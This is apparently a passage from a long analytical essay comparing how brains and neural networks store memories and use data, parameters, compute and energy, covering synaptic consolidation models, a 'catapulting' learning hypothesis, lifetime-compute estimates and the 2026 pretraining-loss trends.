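Raising q makes each memory stronger, but newer memories then overwrite it sooner. A memory's signal falls to the level of the noise after about ln(q√N)/q newer memories. This number is largest when q is e/√N, where it equals √N/e. With simple synapses, having a hundred times as many therefore makes memories last only ten times longer.

Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi (2016), in *Computational principles of synaptic memory consolidation*, showed that more complex synapses can retain memories for much longer. Their synapse works like a row of beakers joined by tubes, each beaker larger than the one before and each tube narrower. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's current strength. A new memory changes that level quickly, and the change then seeps slowly into the larger beakers, which later push the first one back towards its old level. A memory's strength falls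 in proportion to 1/√t, where t is its age, instead of exponentially, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

For a network of 100 million synapses, √N is 10,000. The last row of the table assumes that the traces of older memories add noise in proportion to the logarithm of N, which reduces the lifetime from N to about N/ln N.

| Type of synapse | Signal when the memory is new, compared with the noise | Newer memories it survives |
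|---|---|---|
| Simple, q = 10% | 1,000 times | about 70 |
| Simple, q = 1% | 100 times | about 460 |
| Simple, q = 0.027% (the best value) | 2.7 times | about 3,700 |
| Complex | about 2,300 times | about 5 million |

Complex synapses keep memories more than a thousand times longer than the best simple ones, and the memories start out far stronger. Each complex synapse needs only about a dozen internal variables. Real synapses change over several timescales, so this model describes them better than a single adjustable number does.

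The same formulas apply to a whole brain with 100 trillion synapses. If every fixation formed a memory, simple synapses would keep each one for at most 3.7 million fixations, or about three weeks. Around 260 billion complex synapses could keep the memories of all ten billion fixations in a lifetime. That is less than 0.3% of the brain's total, so storing these memories would not explain why the brain has so many synapses.

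The brain probably needs more synapses than the formula for complex synapses suggests. The formula assumes that something can read every synapse at once, but a neuron can read only its own. With 10,000 complex synapses, one neuron could retain a memory while about 1,100 newer ones were stored, so lasting memories would have to involve many neurons. Real experiences also resemble one another, unlike the random patterns in the model, and nobody knows how many of them the brain tries to keep.

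People's poor memories are a problem for this explanation. Branwen points out that adults lose nearly all memory of their early childhood, and that most people can't say which way Lincoln faces on an American penny. If the brain has spare synapses to store memories, it keeps surprisingly few. But some forgotten memories leave traces, such as quicker recognition of a blurred picture, and people keep skills like walking and speaking after they forget learning them. The need to learn in one pass could therefore explain a good part of the brain's size, even if brains and neural networks generalise equally well.

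### The catapulting hypothesis

Branwen's own explanation is almost the reverse. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that forgetting is a side effect of how people come to understand things, and that memorising too much gets in the way. On this view, a brain has far more parameters than its data require and uses a very high learning rate, so each experience changes its weights a great deal.

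The idea builds on grokking, an effect seen when researchers trained small networks on simple arithmetic problems. The networks soon memorised the answers but failed almost every new problem. After much more training, some began to solve new problems too, because they had switched from memorised answers to a method that worked. Weight decay made this more likely. Grokking takes far too many passes through the training data to be practical for a large language model, so Branwen looks for a faster way to reach the same kind of solution.

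A high learning rate might provide it. Training moves a network downhill on a loss landscape into a valley. Near the bottom, the loss is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the lowest point and λ measures how steep the sides are. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If η is 0.1 and λ is 5, the distance halves at every step and the network settles. If λ is 30, the network overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side, then four times as far, until it leaves the valley. At this learning rate, a network can stay only in valleys where λ is below 20.

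Branwen expects memorised answers to occupy narrow valleys, because they need precise weights, and general methods to occupy wide ones, because many settings of the weights produce them. Large steps would then throw the network out of memorised solutions. In this account, the network needs an enormous number of parameters because only a very large network has smooth paths between valleys.

This would explain several puzzles. People would forget details because their synapses keep changing. Children would get worse for a while before they improve, much as the loss jumps each time a training program raises the learning rate. Childhood would be long because the steps have to happen one after another. Branwen also cites people with extraordinary memories, such as Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. Shereshevsky remembered almost everything but struggled with figures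 of speech and with recognising faces.

The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, and Branwen rates it "unlikely". Stories about a few exceptional people are weak evidence about everyone else, and Branwen admits that in ordinary studies of learning, better memory seems to help understanding. In Frank's data, vocabulary growth speeds up smoothly, although separate skills could still develop in jumps. Recent experiments with 100 to 200 million tokens support the essay's claim that large, heavily regularised networks do better on little data, and one of them raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles. But their gains came gradually, largely from averaging many networks, and nobody reported a sudden switch from memorising to understanding.

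### Testing it

A full test would take a lot of compute. Branwen imagines a dense network (one that uses all of its weights on every token) with 10 to 100 trillion parameters, trained on about 100 million carefully chosen words using a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. That is at least 75,000 parameters per token, more than the brain has per word. One pass through the text with 100 trillion parameters would take about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the method would probably need many passes.

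Branwen therefore suggests starting with arithmetic problems, which are easy to generate and check. Researchers would take an existing language model, find the hardest 0.1% of problems, and compare training methods by how fast errors on those problems fall during training. A catapulted network might do worse than an ordinary one at first, and might stay worse on easy problems for a long time. The essay's examples of failed arithmetic come from models from 2024 and earlier, so a test today would need harder problems.

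The relevant comparison is between exponents. Suppose the ordinary method's errors fall as D^−0.3, where D is the amount of training, and the catapulted network's fall as D^−0.6 but start ten times higher. The second network overtakes the first only after D has grown more than 2,000-fold. Researchers could easily give up before then, as Branwen warns. This also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that the experiment stopped too soon. Looking inside the network would help test it, since a successful network should contain a recognisable method for arithmetic instead of a collection of shortcuts.

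A test using image recognition would take less compute. Researchers could train a small network in cycles on a standard set of photographs, then try it on pictures chosen to be difficult, such as sketches or photographs that usually fool such networks.

Researchers could also test whether the network resists adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. The usual defence is to train on such images, but this often makes the network less accurate on ordinary ones. Branwen argues that few existing theories could explain a small network that became resistant merely from long training with an unusual learning rate and stayed accurate. One graphics processor is enough to test this part of the hypothesis.

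## Comparing the compute efficiency of brains and networks

Forecasters care more about how much computation the brain uses to learn than about which algorithm it uses, because the amount is a rough guide to what a machine would need. The usual estimate is that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, and several companies have already trained language models with more computation than that. Brains learn much more efficiently than machines by some measures and much less efficiently by others.

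### Four kinds of efficiency

Efficiency is performance divided by the amount of some resource, and a learner uses at least four: data, parameters, compute and energy. The table compares a 32-year-old with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The person is assumed to listen and read at the highest rates Frank gives, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. The model's compute is estimated with the 6ND rule, counting only the parameters it uses on each token. Its energy use is estimated assuming Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 700 watts.

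| Resource | Person aged 32 | Kimi K2 | Which used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language data | 0.9 billion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens | Person, by about 17,000 times |
| Synapses or parameters | 164 trillion | 1 trillion | Kimi K2, by about 160 times |
| Compute | about 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Person, by about 3 times |
| Energy | about 6 megawatt-hours | about 570 megawatt-hours | Person, by about 100 times |

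The compute figures are too close to tell which is larger, because the estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Efficiency also depends on performance, which the table leaves out. Kimi K2 can write in many languages but can't cook a meal or drive a car, so the comparison depends on the task.

Improving one kind of efficiency often worsens another. In the experiments with 100 million tokens, the best ensembles reached a given loss with a thirteenth of the usual data, but they processed about 75 times as many tokens as an ordinary model would have. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 save compute but store far more parameters.

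The clearest advantage of brains over machines is energy per FLOP. An H100 performs about as many FLOP per second as the usual estimate for a brain but draws 35 times as much power. Real training runs use even more energy per FLOP, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and need cooling.

If the comparison starts from sunlight, as some people argue it should, the brain's 35-fold lead shrinks to less than twofold, because crops turn at most about 1% of the sunlight they receive into food energy, while a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. But this adjustment mostly reflects the difference between farms and power plants and has little to do with how the brain computes.

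Steven Byrnes gives a better reason to play down the energy gap. Even if a machine running a brain-like algorithm used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. It would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost $14 an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The lifetime estimate

The usual figure for the brain's computing speed comes from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software.

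Carlsmith's main method counts the signals that pass through synapses. He assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that imitating the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. That is close to a physical limit, because erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power only about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

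At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of a billion seconds, or about 32 years. With Carlsmith's range for the speed, the total could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶. The choice of age matters much less, since the total is about 6 × 10²³ by age 18 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ by age 80. These figures include time asleep, when neurons keep firing.

The 6ND rule gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹⁰ fixations, only six times the lifetime estimate, but this agreement is mostly luck. The rule assumes that the learner uses every parameter on every data point, whereas a synapse does something only when a spike arrives. At Carlsmith's firing rates, roughly 70% to 97% of synapses receive no spike during a fixation lasting a third of a second. The rule also counts backpropagation's backward sweep, which nobody has found in the brain. These differences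 suggest that the rule overestimates the brain's compute, but imitating a spike's effect may take far more than the six FLOP that the rule allows, which would offset the overestimate.

Carlsmith's number is also an estimate of the compute that would be *enough* to match a brain. It could be too low if electrical spikes in dendrites do a lot of useful computation, or too high if much of the brain's activity is redundant in ways a computer could avoid. Jacob Cannell, for instance, uses a lower figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

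### How Cotra's forecast used the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's figure in a 2020 forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, of how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods.

The lifetime estimate was one of them. It starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which she raised by several orders of magnitude because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. She gave it a weight of only 5%, partly because 10²⁴ FLOP was nearly within reach in 2020 (GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10²³), yet nobody had built anything close to the system she had in mind.

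Three other estimates, with a combined weight of 65%, assumed a neural network as large as a brain, so a second of its thought would take about as much compute as a second of ours. But they took the amount of training data from scaling laws for machines, under which bigger networks need much more data. The estimates differed in how long a model would have to work on a task before getting feedback. The shortest range was from a second to about 17 minutes, the middle one went up to 12 days and the longest up to 32 years. Longer tasks provide less feedback for the same amount of compute, so each move to a longer range raised the total compute about a thousandfold.

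The last two estimates were based on evolution. One, about 10³³ FLOP, treated the bytes of the human genome as the parameters that training has to set. The other, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems. Cotra gave each of these 10%, and left 10% for the possibility that none of the six would be enough. The combined median was around 10³⁵ FLOP. She expected better algorithms to reduce this over time, and put the median date at about 2050, then moved it to 2040 two years later.

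The forecast therefore pairs the same brain with two very different amounts of data. The lifetime estimate includes whatever lets people learn from so little data, while the neural-network estimates keep the brain's size but assume that this ability is missing. A table shows how much this matters.

| Learner | Parameters | Data points | Compute | Compared with the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
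| Brain-sized network with a lifetime of fixations | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 times |
| Brain-sized network at 20 tokens per parameter | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.2 million times |
| Large language model | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 60 times |
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's figure | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁰ fixations | 10²⁴ FLOP | – |

The second network is the same size as the first but takes 200,000 times as much compute, entirely because of the extra data. Only the remaining factor of six comes from using the 6ND rule instead of Carlsmith's figure. If each fixation counted as a thousand tokens and the network had to process every token separately, the first row would rise to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still 200 times less than the second row.

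No one could train the second network on text, because it would need more than 60 times LeCun's estimate of the freely available text on the internet. The compute estimate for this network makes more sense if we assume that machines never become more data-efficient. If they do, the compute needed for a brain-sized network could fall most of the way to the figure in the first row, and forecast dates based on the second row would be far too late.

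### What to compare with a training run

Byrnes argues that training a model should be compared to learning within one lifetime. In his analogy, the genome is like the training code, which evolution wrote and a brain runs for a few decades. The rival view is that evolution trained the brain and childhood only adjusts it. On that view, brains look far less compute-efficient than networks, because Cotra's estimate of evolution's compute is about 10¹⁵ times a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of today's frontier models.

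The size of the genome supports Byrnes's view. Its 750 megabytes are too few to encode a trained brain, so the synapses must get most of their settings after birth. But in his analogy, evolution's search corresponds to writing the code, and AI companies do that work too. They run many experiments before each big training run, and these can take more compute in total than the run itself. A fair comparison with one lifetime leaves out these experiments, just as it leaves out evolution.

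Cannell agrees that a lifetime is the right unit of comparison. In an exchange about Cotra's forecast, he estimated that a brain uses about 10²³ FLOP by age 30, a third of what it took to train GPT-3. He considered GPT-3 comparable at best to the language areas, perhaps a tenth of the brain, and concluded that brains were at least ten times more efficient per FLOP.

He was replying to a reader who thought the Chinchilla result should lower Cotra's numbers. The reader argued that if brains have so many synapses only because animals are short of data, a machine with plenty of text could match a person while using a much smaller network and less compute. Cannell answered that ability depends mostly on total compute, and that a network twice as large trained for half as long ends up about as capable. He added that even if a small network catches up after enough training, the larger one will learn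 faster from new data, and he regards that as most of what we mean by intelligence.

Some evidence supports the claim about learning speed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, it reported that larger models were better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In the experiments on 200 million tokens, larger networks also learned more from the same text, though the benefit levelled off at around twice the data efficiency. The claim about total compute is weaker. It roughly holds near the compute-optimal split, but by the Chinchilla formula, a transformer with a brain-like ratio of parameters to data has four times the avoidable loss of a balanced one with the same compute. Cannell himself has used that formula to argue that human brains are too big for their data, which is in tension with the idea that greater size speeds up learning.

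Others think that models already beat brains per FLOP because of how much they know, as Hinton's comparison between GPT-4 and a single person suggests. In a century, a brain performs about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what Kimi K2's pretraining took. For the same compute, the model can hold about 120 times as many bits as Zheng and Meister estimate a person takes in over that century.

Models look even more efficient when they are used. Reading a 100,000-word manual takes a person nearly seven hours and about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Kimi K2 can process the same manual with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than 2,000 times less. However, the person may still remember the gist a year later, while the model loses it when the conversation ends. Much of the brain's compute during reading also goes to seeing and moving rather than to understanding the manual.

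Networks' advantage grows further if we divide a model's training compute among its users. For a million users, Kimi K2's pretraining comes to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, which a brain uses in 50 minutes. But every new person has to learn again what others already know, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some skills take many lifetimes of learning to produce even one expert. Suppose that 10,000 children study full time at Go schools for every one who becomes world champion. The compute behind that champion is then 10²⁸ FLOP, and the same amount is needed again to replace the champion in old age, while a Go program needs one successful training run and keeps its skill. This comparison overstates the machine's lead, because the other 9,999 children also learned to talk, read and cross the road, and I would not count all of that compute toward Go. Still, the compute of a single lifetime is too low an estimate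 for abilities that few people ever reach.

### Compute in current training runs

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but several figures came out in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that compute tracks capability less closely than outsiders expect.

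The LessWrong user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter replies there that the word "most" allows that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Open models allow a more exact comparison, because their developers publish the number of tokens and anyone can count the parameters. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the coding company Magic, estimates the training compute of four open models and two of Magic's own runs, using the 6ND rule with active parameters. The table gives each model's loss, in bits per byte of text, on private code that Magic kept out of its own training.

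| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute | Loss on private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.202 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.203 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.206 |
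| Magic, larger run | – | – | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.194 |
| Magic, smaller run | – | – | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.202 |

All four open models used 2 to 10 times the estimated lifetime compute of a brain. Magic's smaller run matched the best of them on code with about a sixth of a lifetime's compute, or half of what GPT-3 used. Cannell's comparison is now badly out of date, because GPT-3 was his evidence that brains were at least ten times more efficient, and the same compute now produces a much better model.

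Magic prioritized code and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport in training, so the result doesn't mean that its smaller model knows as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Predicting text well is also different from solving problems. After a short course of reinforcement learning, Magic's smaller model solved 31% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems and its larger one solved 72%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, probably after far more reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's Claude 5.1 solved 98%.

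On raw compute, the lifetime estimate has held up better than Cotra's neural-network estimates. Most frontier models that solve nearly all of those problems were trained with less than 100 times a lifetime's compute, while training a brain-sized network on 20 tokens per parameter would take at least 10,000 times more compute than those models used. But Cotra was estimating the compute needed with 2020 methods, and methods have improved a great deal since then.

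*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls, ranging from about 2.8 to 4 times a year. Over six years, that compounds to a 500- to 4,000-fold reduction. Matching a 10²⁶ FLOP run from 2026 with 2020's methods would then take between 5 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, not far below the 1.2 × 10³⁰ in the table of four learners. With this correction, her lower neural-network estimates look much more reasonable.

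The correction could be too large. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and public text from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better methods improved it 3.7-fold, which makes about 44-fold if the two gains multiply. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so bigger models may have gained more. With a factor of 44, today's 10²⁶ FLOP would correspond to about 4 × 10²⁷, roughly halfway between the lifetime estimate and the brain-sized network on a logarithmic scale.

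If most of the gain came from choosing better text rather than improving the models, a good part of a person's efficiency per FLOP could likewise come from seeing and hearing better data, without any difference in how synapses change.

### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released rare measurements that seemed to show machines improving much faster than before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this loss as a shared measure of progress when they agree on safety limits.

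Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, co-wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the loss of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The loss uses natural logarithms, so the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second.

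By the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the avoidable loss, so each one should lower the loss by less than the last. Ordinary scaling therefore doesn't produce a curve like this. Either OpenAI's compute grew much faster in 2026 or its methods and data improved.

OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from compute efficiency.

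The steep part of the curve may also have a fairly ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem and put two years of accumulated research into one model, then trained larger ones with computing capacity it already had. If so, the curve shouldn't stay as steep. The long flat stretch beforehand fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

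Mowshowitz also reports a worry from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it himself. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token would rise even if the model were no worse. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the bend.

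Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki and stressed that pretraining loss does not reflect any gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

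Any measure of performance per FLOP must therefore include the compute used for reinforcement learning, as McCandlish's figure does. Reinforcement learning also makes the comparison with humans harder, because people do both kinds of learning at once and nobody knows how much of a lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP went to each.

If the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling by a factor of three to four each year, developers will be able to reproduce a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime by about 2030. They could do so sooner if the change in OpenAI's curve came mostly from better algorithms. If it came from a backlog of research and idle chips, the older trend is the better guide.
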